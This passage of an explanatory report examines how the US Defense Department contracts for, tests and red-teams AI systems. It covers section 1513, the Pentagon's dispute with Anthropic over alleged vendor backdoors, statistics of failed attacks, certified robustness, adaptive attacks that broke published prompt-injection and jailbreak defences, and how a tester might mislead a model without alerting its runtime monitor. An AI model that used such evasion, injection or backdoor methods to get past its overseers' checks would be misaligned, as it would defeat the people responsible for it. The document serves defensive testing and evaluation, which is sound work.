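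5. *The contracts.* The secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's procurement rules, or "take other similar action". The change must oblige companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department to follow the framework.
6. *The costs.* The secretary must weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks.
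7. *The report.* The secretary had to update the congressional defence committees on progress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026.

Section 1513 doesn't require a test of the finished model, set a pass mark or specify who decides what to do with a model found to be poisoned. Building on CMMC makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief has to get into the contractor's network, but it does less against poisoning. The contractor could guard its network perfectly and still train the detector on public photographs that someone tampered with years earlier.

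The framework may also give the detector low priority. Congress wanted the framework to concentrate on highly capable systems that would most interest cyber attackers, and a small image model on a drone is unlikely to be one of them, however much a unit depends on it.

The duty to weigh costs is reasonable in principle, because security checks take time and money. But while a programme manager can count the weeks a provenance check adds to the schedule, nobody can count the backdoors it prevented, and the section provides no method for estimating them. This will probably make it easier for contractors to argue for a lighter requirement than for security staff to defend a strict one.

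*CMMC for AI?*, a January 2026 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls section 1513 "an important first". There is no confirmation that the June report has been delivered or the procurement rule drafted. Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the rule, and another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, notes that changes to procurement regulations can take two to four years or longer. A programme office buying a model this winter should therefore not assume that section 1513 has added any terms to its contract.

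### Terms to put in the contract

Until there is a rule, the buyer has to negotiate its own protection. Four contract terms matter most for adversarial attacks, and the table compares them with the American and British rules covered so far.

| Term | What it should secure | Position under these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Weights where possible, otherwise enough queries for a serious attack, with output probabilities | NSPM-11 requires testing in general terms, and section 1513 has no access term |
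| Data provenance | A list of data sources and earlier models, with hashes, for each version delivered | JSP 936 makes British teams keep records, while section 1513 names poisoning but requires no record |
| Notice of changes | Warning before the supplier changes the model, its training data or its filters | Section 1513 covers monitoring and incident reporting, but not notice of a new version |
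| Permission to red-team | The right to attack the system, use outside testers and share the results within government | No express permission in section 1513 |

Other procurement clauses may already give the Pentagon some of these rights, and individual contracts can too. An assessor should therefore ask to see the contract.

The terms depend on one another. Permission to red-team the intelligence assistant is much less useful if the supplier can replace the model a week later without telling anyone. With access to the detector's weights, the army can scan for backdoors, but if it finds one, it needs the provenance record to work out whether the same data went into its other systems.

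Suppliers have good reasons to resist sharing model weights and lists of data sources. A company's weights may be its most valuable property, and every copy adds to the risk of theft. A list of data sources can reveal trade secrets or invite copyright claims. The two sides could agree that the buyer's testers will run white-box tests on the supplier's premises or in a secure government facility, without taking away a copy of the weights. This would work provided that the supplier can't choose which attacks the testers try.

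The Pentagon has made one AI contract term compulsory. Under its January 2026 strategy, officials must put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The clause covers how the department may use a model and doesn't oblige the supplier to provide weights, records or warnings. It may help testers indirectly, since attacking one's own copy of a model is normally lawful. It also led to a public dispute about how much influence a supplier keeps over its model.

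### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for defence customers barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to drop these limits. On 3 March 2026 US defence secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and his department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

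Unlike the threats above, the one the Pentagon described has the vendor as the suspected attacker. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and warned that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The best public account of what a vendor can do is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or technically enforce its own usage limits. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies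 would test before operational use.

The vendor therefore has most of its influence during training. A buyer can find some of the effects, such as refusals, by trying its own questions before it signs. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice.

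A deliberate backdoor would be much harder to find. According to the court, evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that mimic real work and compare its answers with those of people and other baselines. That is a sensible test of ability, but like other ordinary tests it would probably miss a backdoor. TrojAI's findings give some technical support to the Pentagon's worry about backdoors, but they apply equally to every other vendor, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

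The Pentagon had relied on two laws with different routes for review, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts (Mayer Brown, 2026), with conflicting results.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its authority under section 3252, a procurement law. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. The court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. It also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

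The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the opinion, on the concern at the May hearing that the model is "still unpredictable". At the same hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of maliciousness.

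On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Until it acts, the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law despite losing in California.

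Outside reactions focus on how much control a military buyer needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what might count.

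Thayer's concern is reasonable for a model that runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor could withdraw or replace it at any time. It is weaker for a fixed copy on government systems, where the vendor's restrictions are only written terms. The Pentagon can reduce the risk of withdrawal or replacement by insisting on a copy it controls and on notice of any new version. Neither measure would reveal a backdoor introduced during training. Excluding one company doesn't remove that risk either, because the Pentagon's testers would face the same limits with whichever model replaced Claude.

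## Measuring resistance to attack in the laboratory

The army's engineers have to find out in developmental testing how well a model it buys resists attack. Many of their methods come from testing hardware. Testers can fly an aircraft at a few speeds and heights and infer how it will behave in between, because they know from physics where its behaviour changes abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that there is usually no theory to predict where a trained model's behaviour will change in this way. Failures can be scattered across the range of inputs, sometimes between two test points that the model passed. The guidebook therefore advises testers to search for a model's worst performance and measure it separately from the average.

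### From a threat model to a score

A laboratory test of the vehicle detector might go like this.

1. *Fix the version.* The testers record the exact weights, the cut-off for drawing a box and any filters. Their results apply only to that version.
2. *Measure ordinary performance.* They run the detector on 1,000 unaltered pictures of trucks. Suppose it finds 950.
3. *Set the attacker's budget.* They write down what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows, and how many tries and how much computing time the attacker gets.
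4. *Attack.* They attack every picture within that budget. Suppose the detector loses 190 of the 950 trucks.
5. *Count false alarms.* They run the detector on pictures with no trucks in them.

Accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, is the share of all the trucks that the detector still finds, here 760 out of 1,000, or 76 per cent. The attack success rate is 190 out of 950, or 20 per cent, because it excludes the 50 trucks that the detector would have missed anyway. Some teams divide by all 1,000 and report 19 per cent, so a reader should check which total a percentage is based on.

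A low attack success rate means little unless the system still does its job. A detector that drew boxes over the whole landscape would find every truck despite any attack, which is why false alarms matter. Similarly, an intelligence assistant that refused to summarise anything would never give a false summary.

The attacker's computing budget can change the result more than the choice of model does. Suppose attackers can hide 5 per cent of trucks from a detector with an hour of computing per picture, 20 per cent with a day and 60 per cent with a week. A supplier could truthfully report only the 5 per cent, but a hostile state can spend a week. Testers should therefore report success rates at several budgets. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, testing stopped before it reached the detector's limit.

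Testers can also check their attack software by removing the limit on how much it may change the image. An attacker allowed to repaint the whole picture can erase the truck, so the success rate should reach 100 per cent. If it doesn't, the software has a fault, and the earlier scores probably overstate the detector's resistance to attack.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose testers plant 300 documents for the intelligence assistant and none of them misleads it. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The testers look for the largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time:

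(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If testers attack a system 300 times and every attempt fails, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate of such attacks is no higher than about 1 per cent. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

A rate of 1 per cent sounds safe, but an opponent can try again. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

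1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A system can therefore withstand all 300 attempts in a test and still be weak enough that an opponent would probably get past it within 100 tries. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true rate at 95 per cent confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 per cent | 95 per cent |
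| 300 | 1.0 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent |

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 documents contain only ten different injections, each pasted into 30 reports. If an injection that fails in one report nearly always fails in the others, the testers have effectively made about ten attempts. Ten failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent.

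Even with 3,000 independent attempts, testers learn only about attacks like the ones they tried. If they took all their attacks from a public list, the 0.1 per cent limit applies only to attacks from that list, and a larger sample from it would not extend the limit to other attacks.

### A guarantee and the size of change it covers

Certified robustness avoids this problem for some attacks. It is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter a model's answer, including changes nobody has thought of. The best-known way to get this guarantee for a large image model is randomised smoothing. It applies most directly to models that give a whole picture one label, such as a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a truck.

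1. The tester makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).
2. The model labels every noisy copy.
3. The most common label becomes the answer. The guarantee covers this voting procedure, which the system must also use in the field, and does not cover the original model on its own.
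4. The tester estimates *p*, the probability that the model gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and calculates the radius *R*:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution, gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction *p* of values falls. No change smaller than *R* can alter the winning label. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each pixel value.

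The guarantee holds because an attacker who changes the picture by δ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If δ is small compared with the noise, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack overlap heavily, so the model labels much the same pictures as before. In the worst case, the winning label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). That probability stays above one half, which is enough to win the vote, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

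If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The tester can't observe *p* directly, but if the model labels 300 out of 300 noisy copies as trucks, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, by the same arithmetic as for 300 failed attacks.

Now suppose an attacker places a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels on the truck. Each pixel has three values, so the patch covers 7,500 values. If it shifts every one of them by 0.5, the size of the change is:

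√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

That is about 37 times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover the patch, and the classifier may or may not resist it. The certificate covers a shift of 0.5 in all three values of one pixel, but not the same shift in two pixels. Covering the patch at the same *p* would take a σ of nearly 19, and noise that strong, many times larger than the full range of a pixel value, would hide the truck.

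A supplier who describes a model as "certified robust" should therefore state the radius, how they measured the size of changes to a picture, and the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Researchers have also developed certificates for patches up to a set area, which would suit the vehicle detector better.

The guidebook also describes formal methods, which can prove that a network will never produce certain outputs over a given range of inputs, but these are hard to apply to large models. One tool, Neurify, verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 neurons, which the Department of Defense notes is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Pixel noise also has no simple counterpart in text, because the harm a planted paragraph does has little to do with its length. Testers of the intelligence assistant therefore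 have to rely mainly on attacking it.

### Why tests against fixed attacks overstate safety

The simplest attack test runs a stored list of attacks that worked on earlier systems. It takes few resources and is repeatable, and two laboratories can compare their results. But a developer can train a model on the same list or tune a filter to catch it. The score then improves even if the system is no better at resisting other attacks.

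*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. All 12 failed. The attack success rate was above 90 per cent for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Two of the defences try to keep the model on the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the outside material. Attacks in a standard fixed test succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95 per cent of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from 2 to 96 per cent. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three failed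 more than 90 per cent of the time and the best failed 71 per cent of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the contestants together succeeded every time. Testers who rely only on automated attacks could therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

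These rates don't predict what a foreign intelligence service would achieve against a particular agency. The researchers gave themselves ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much effort it would take to break. They could also refine an attack over many tries, so a rate of 96 per cent is not comparable with the 0.5 per cent of single attempts that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the public contest described earlier. Secrecy helped a defence called MELON a little. Attacks on it succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing of its design and 95 per cent when the attacker knew everything. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

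Later experiments support the main finding. In the 2026 comparison described earlier, Meta-SecAlign still looked safe on the fixed goals. Kurakin and colleagues used AI agents as attackers, and the agents beat even the most robust models in their study. But some of those models resisted much better than others, so an adaptive test can help a buyer choose between systems even if none resists every attack.

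*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 300 references, similarly concludes that defences optimised for fixed attacks often do worse against adaptive or unfamiliar ones. The survey is not a separate experiment, but it covers image models as well as language models. The problem is older than language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers have regularly broken image defences from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. Retraining an image model on attacks gives it meaningful resistance only if the developer recomputes the attacks against the model throughout training, and even then the resistance extends only to the kinds of attack used.

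For an adaptive test of the assistant, the agency would give its testers a full description of the defences, including the filters. The testers, some of them people and some software, would revise their attacks after each result until they had used up a budget fixed in advance. A person would check the apparent successes, because the language models that often grade such tests can be fooled. If the testers found nothing, they could report that they had failed to break this version within this budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can support a stronger claim.

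The same applies to a system with a monitor. The Pentagon's guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a model and switches to a simpler, more dependable system when the model appears unreliable. The guidebook calls for testers to verify that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable. An adaptive tester would also look for an input that misleads the model without alerting the monitor.

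### What the Pentagon's test guidance asks for

Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what the department requires of testing, while guidebooks supply the detail. One of these instructions, DoD Instruction 5000.89, covers test and evaluation. A Department of Defense (2023) briefing described a planned manual on cyber testing to supplement it, with an emphasis on requirements that testers can measure.

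By February 2025 the department was preparing another test instruction, which the AI guidebook cites under the placeholder number 5000.DT. According to the guidebook, test plans should include events to evaluate performance, interoperability, reliability and cybersecurity. An attack on a model could come under performance or cybersecurity but has no heading of its own, so the teams testing those two areas could each assume that the other was covering it.

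The AI guidebook is the most detailed of the developmental test documents. Its glossary defines adversarial inputs and gives the example of camouflage that confuses image models but not people, much like the painted truck. It describes automated tests that use each result to choose the next input, much as an adaptive attacker would. It also warns that the usual statistical designs tend to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are.

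The standard metrics it names for classifiers are accuracy, precision, recall and F1. For the vehicle detector, precision is the share of boxes that really contain a truck, and recall is the share of trucks that get a box. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Testers could calculate any of these metrics on attacked pictures. In the earlier example, recall was 95 per cent on ordinary pictures and 76 per cent under attack. But the definition of recall doesn't require testers to calculate the second figure. The guidebook doesn't list attack success rate among its metrics, and its advice on adversarial testing doesn't set an attacker's budget or a pass mark.

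That advice is also optional. According to the guidebook, search-based attacks "may be useful" for finding inputs on which a model fails, and may be needed to find serious defects efficiently. One question on the guidebook's checklist is whether the team has "adequately characterized" brittleness and robustness, but the team decides what is adequate. A team could answer yes after slightly altering a few pictures and recording the result.

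Another document, DoD Instruction 5000.61, comes closest to making a test compulsory. It requires the Department of Defense to verify, validate and accredit the models it uses, to establish that each is fit for a particular purpose. The department interprets this as covering machine-learning models, and includes a check for vulnerability to adversarial inputs, whether they arrive by cyberattack or through manipulation of the environment, such as paint on a truck. However, when the guidebook came out, the military services had not published procedures or standards for doing this with machine-learning models. A reviewer could cite the instruction to demand an evasion test, but not to specify how hard the test should be.

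The guidebook is less useful for testing the intelligence assistant. It describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves fuller treatment to a later edition. It also leaves cyber risks specific to AI to a new version of the Pentagon's cyber test guidebook. A slide from CSIAC (2025), the Pentagon's information centre for cybersecurity, lists an online appendix on AI-enabled systems for August 2025. A tester would look there for rules on prompt injection, but it is unconfirmed whether the appendix has been published.

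The guidebook summarises the Chief Digital and AI Office's own test frameworks, which cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it and its performance in realistic missions. The methods for testing a model include adversarial testing and red teaming. For an integrated system, the office recommends using a threat model to identify likely attacks and build test cases. It names poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks, and advises testers to develop metrics for a system's vulnerabilities, which suggests that the office did not think suitable metrics existed yet. According to the guidebook, threat models usually take considerable money and expertise to build and update. The office has a separate toolkit for generative AI, which may cover language models in more detail.

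*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which staff of the same office helped to write, proposes that each programme draw its evidence together into an explicit argument that its system will work without unacceptable risk. The paper describes how specialists can miss an attack when each checks only part of a system. A cyber team tests the software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board checks the machinery, but neither tries an altered image that makes the machine move dangerously. The paper calls for rigorous red-teaming and robustness testing, but deliberately leaves many details open, including which risk-assessment method the developer uses.

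| Document | Measures | Adaptive attack | Attacker's budget | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidebook (2025) | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and others | Suggests attacks that adjust to earlier results | Not set | Not set for attacks |
| Chief Digital and AI Office frameworks, as summarised in the guidebook | Testers to develop metrics for vulnerability | Adversarial testing and red teaming, with no strength specified | Threat model recommended, but no budget set | Not set for attacks |
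| Kapusta and colleagues' proposal | Left open | Red-teaming and robustness testing, with no strength specified | Left open | Risk must be acceptable to those responsible |

The Department of Defense's newer advice still includes adversarial testing. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in September, lists it among the methods for planning and carrying out tests. Operational testers have a separate manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

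These documents can help a programme office a good deal in testing its system properly. But an office that is short of time can follow the same advice with a weak attack and a small budget, and an official who doesn't know what to ask may see little difference between its report and that of a proper test.

### The argument over pass marks

The officials who wrote this guidance had defensible reasons for leaving out a pass mark. The Department of Defense warns that setting evaluation criteria too early can interfere with the repeated rounds of development and testing that machine learning needs. The department's developmental test office also acknowledges, on the page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that assessment methods and tools are still emerging. A mark based on today's attacks could soon be out of date. An official relying on the fixed prompt-injection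 test could have approved defences that adaptive attackers later beat more than nine times in ten.

A published mark also gives contractors something to train for. The guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical detector whose maker earns a bonus for detecting attacks, and so trains it to favour detection so heavily that false alarms may make it unusable. A contractor paid for a low attack success rate might similarly deliver an assistant that ignores every unusual document, including the ones an analyst most needs. Nasr and colleagues say that developers should not treat even adaptive automated attacks as a target, and that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break.

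These are good arguments against a fixed list of attacks, but they don't count for much against a limit on the success rate. An agency can work out a limit from its mission. Suppose its analysts expect a hostile service to get about 20 planted documents a year in front of the assistant, and the agency will accept a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them works. The highest tolerable success rate *p* then satisfies:

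1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.10, so p ≈ 0.53 per cent

The testers would need about 570 independent attempts without a success to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Because the calculation does not depend on which attacks they use, they can introduce new attacks every year and keep them from the contractor without changing the limit. The agency would revise the limit only if it changed its estimate of the threat or the risk it would accept.

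The requirement should state both the limit and the attacker's budget. It should also set a minimum for ordinary performance, so that the contractor can't pass by making the assistant useless. The guidebook's warning about comparative requirements applies here too, because if a detector must perform "as well as humans", it is unclear whether it must match the best analyst or the average one, and whether it must do so on ordinary trucks or painted ones.

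Requiring that no attack succeed would reject some good systems. If the assistant's true rate were 0.1 per cent, well inside the limit, it would still have a 43 per cent chance of failing at least once in 570 attempts. Testers can allow for this by running more attempts. To show that the true rate is no higher than 1 per cent, they need 299 attempts with no success, 473 with one or 628 with two. They have to choose one of these plans before they start, because a team that keeps extending the test until it gets a passing result will also pass systems that should fail.

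A programme office is unlikely to paint 300 trucks to test the vehicle detector. If the detector found all of 20 painted trucks, the testers could rule out only an attack success rate above about 14 per cent. The guidebook asks testers to consider whether a requirement is affordable to check as well as testable in principle. A sensible requirement for the detector might therefore set a strict limit for attacks on digital pictures and a looser one for a small trial with real trucks. The digital test would have to simulate the camera, the distance and the paint well, because Woo and Lee found that simulation could favour the wrong attack.

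A pass mark is most useful if it forces a decision. The rule could send each failure to a named official outside the programme instead of barring every system that fails. The official could reject the system or restrict its use, for example by requiring analysts to read the original documents before acting on a summary. If the official restricted what the assistant itself can do, the testers would attack the restricted version with the same budget and limit.

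## Red teaming and operational testing

A laboratory test measures a model on its own. In service, a vehicle detector is one part of a system that includes a camera, a radio link and an analyst, and an opponent can attack any of them. In operational testing, military users work with real equipment while other people play the opponent. The whole system may prove safer or less safe than the laboratory score suggests.

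### What changes outside the laboratory

Laboratory testers usually count the individual images in which an attack succeeds, but a drone films each truck for several seconds, and an analyst may notice the truck if the detector draws a box around it in just one frame. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 95 per cent of video frames, and the truck stays in view for 100 frames. If the frames were independent, the pattern would hide the truck throughout only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, of the time. The real figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 95 per cent, because a pattern that works at one angle will usually work in the next frame too. Testers have to fly the drone to measure it.

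How many trucks go unnoticed also depends on how the analyst uses the detector. If it misses 40 of 100 patterned trucks, an analyst who watches the whole picture might spot 20 of those, but one who looks only where the software draws boxes would miss all 40.

Similarly, an attack on the intelligence assistant depends on how many planted documents reach the model. If each document the model reads has a 1 per cent chance of success, an opponent has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success when it reads 100. But the agency may collect only 30 of those documents, and the software may fetch only five of them to answer analysts' questions. The chance then falls to about 5 per cent, though it rises again if the same documents keep coming up in later searches.

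Other weaknesses can make an attack on the model easier. A pattern that lowers the detector's score from 0.9 to 0.68 achieves nothing if the software draws a box at 0.5 or above. But if an intruder gets into the ground station and raises that cut-off to 0.7, the same pattern works. Image specialists might dismiss the pattern, and network specialists might think the setting unimportant. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer who manages research at the agency, says researchers haven't fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things" to cause real harm.

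### How a red-team event runs

A web search found no standard Pentagon procedure for testing an AI system by attacking it in the field. A sensible test of the vehicle detector would have six steps.

1. *Agree the scope.* The programme office and the red team write down which version they are testing, which attacks are allowed and what is off limits, such as anything that endangers the aircraft. They name a neutral controller who can stop the trial.
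2. *Set the access.* One group of attackers gets the detector's weights. A second gets only the public network that the contractor started from.
3. *Prepare.* Each group designs patterns on a computer within a fixed number of days, then prints or paints the best ones.
4. *Run the trial.* The drone flies over bare trucks, trucks with a plain sheet and trucks with a pattern, in random order. Analysts do their normal job without knowing which trucks are which, while the controller records where every truck really was.
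5. *Let both sides adapt.* After the first day the attackers may move or redesign their sheets, and the drone's crew may change height or angle. The testers score these later flights separately.
6. *Score and report.* The testers count the trucks that the detector boxed, the trucks that the analysts reported and any wrong decisions that followed.

The plain sheets help separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the truck. Suppose the detector finds 19 of 20 bare trucks, 16 of 20 with a plain sheet and 9 of 20 with a patterned one. The pattern accounts for seven of the ten extra misses, and the covering for the other three. If the pattern added nothing to the covering, a gap of seven or more between plain and patterned sheets would occur by chance about one time in forty. A smaller gap in a trial of this size would be hard to interpret.

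The red team's report should list every attack the team tried, including the failures, with the hours and access each one took. It should also record which defences worked, which is part of a red team's job under the NIST definition that DARPA cites. If the contractor changes the detector, the team has to test it with new patterns, because the contractor may have trained the new version on the old ones.

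A red-team event for the assistant would use a copy of the archive, so that planted reports can't mislead anyone afterwards. The red team would feed in documents through the normal collection route, and analysts would ask their usual questions. The main score would be the number of false statements that reach a finished intelligence report, and a second score would be the number that appear in the assistant's summaries. Comparing the two would show how many false statements the analysts catch.

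### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Of the American documents described so far, it has the strongest wording on attacks against a system like the vehicle detector, because it names evasion and requires a test for it.

| Part of the work | What the manual asks for |
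|---|---|
| Live fire testing | "Must" include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction |
| Tests of the model alone | "May" include its performance under adversarial attack |
| Tests of the whole system | "Must" evaluate the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities |
| Test plans | "Must" account for conditions that push the system outside its limits, such as malicious data poisoning |
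| Users | Testers evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour |
| Access | The programme manager "must" make relevant datasets, trained models and data rights available to the test team |

The evasion requirement applies only to live fire testing, which began as a way to find out whether weapons survive enemy fire and destroy their targets. The manual's examples of such testing now include cyber survivability and electronic attack, but the office buying the detector could still argue that software on a surveillance drone doesn't need it. Only the provision worded with "may" would then apply, and that provision is optional.

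The manual defines evasion as any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results. This includes the painted truck, because the input doesn't have to look normal to a person. The definition of extraction is less useful because it describes using AI to retrieve information from data, which is an ordinary use of AI rather than an attack. A tester who took that definition literally would never try to copy the model.

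The access rule goes further than section 1513. Test organisations are also supposed to help the programme manager write contracts that obtain a model's architecture and weights. With these, a red team can run a white-box attack. The test organisation must withhold some test data from the developer so that nobody can train the model on it.

The manual sets no attacker's budget and no pass mark for attacks. Testers must define an adequate test themselves, and the examples provided concern the variety of the data, not the strength of the attack. The manual also does not specify who decides what to do about a detector that fails.

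The manual doesn't apply to the intelligence assistant, because it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion was cautious in 2024, when few military users had such tools, but it now leaves out the systems the Pentagon is adopting fastest.

The Department of War's official list of current manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still included the manual, with no changes recorded, in a version with entries up to 10 July 2026. The manual may change, because in March 2026 the office that wrote it, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" its test policy and manuals. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive the manual, since it is not a statute. An assessor who wants to rely on the evasion requirement should check both the current list and the programme's waivers.

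### DARPA's SABER programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has worked on attacks of this kind for years. Its earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was announced in 2019 and has since finished. It funded research on defences and shared tools for evaluating them, and most of this work took place in the laboratory.

DARPA's successor programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack. The reason, according to the programme's page, *SABER*, is that researchers had shown since 2014 that they could manipulate AI, but usually in simulations or in physical settings far tidier than a battlefield. Nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. DARPA concluded that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

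DARPA was asking for proposals when it made this case, so it had some reason to stress the gap. Experiments published since then do little to contradict its claim. The outdoor trials with printed sheets and umbrellas used parked cars and consumer drones, not fielded military systems. The Pentagon may have classified results, but Bastian said in 2025 that there was no well-developed capability for assessing the systems already deployed.

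SABER is meant to build a red team that other parts of the Pentagon can copy. It has a single 24-month phase with four stages. In a series of exercises, the team attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years, and it improves its tools between rounds. Repetition matters because one exercise would show only whether that year's attacks worked.

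DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the attackers may tamper with the software environment in which a model runs as well as with its inputs, so an attack like the one on the detector's cut-off would probably qualify. The same document rules out language models, so the Pentagon's main programme for operational red teaming doesn't cover the intelligence assistant, and neither does its operational test manual.

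DARPA's pages on SABER give no budget and no results. Proposals were due on 6 May 2025, so the programme can't complete its 24 months before May 2027. Until DARPA publishes results, SABER's existence is not evidence that any particular system resists attack.

### Who is available to do the testing

In January 2025, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the Pentagon's weapons testers at DOT&E lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and several other technologies. Four months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff.

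Only 106 of the office's 126 authorised civilian posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Although its oversight list shrank and its staffing partly recovered to 45 posts, the office went from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff.

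The losses varied by unit, according to GAO's figures. The Cyber Assessment Program, probably the closest to red teaming, fell from 10 posts to 5 and was back to 9 by January 2026. The air warfare unit, which might oversee the drone, fell from 14 to 4 and recovered only to 6. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise. They also lost access to central test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

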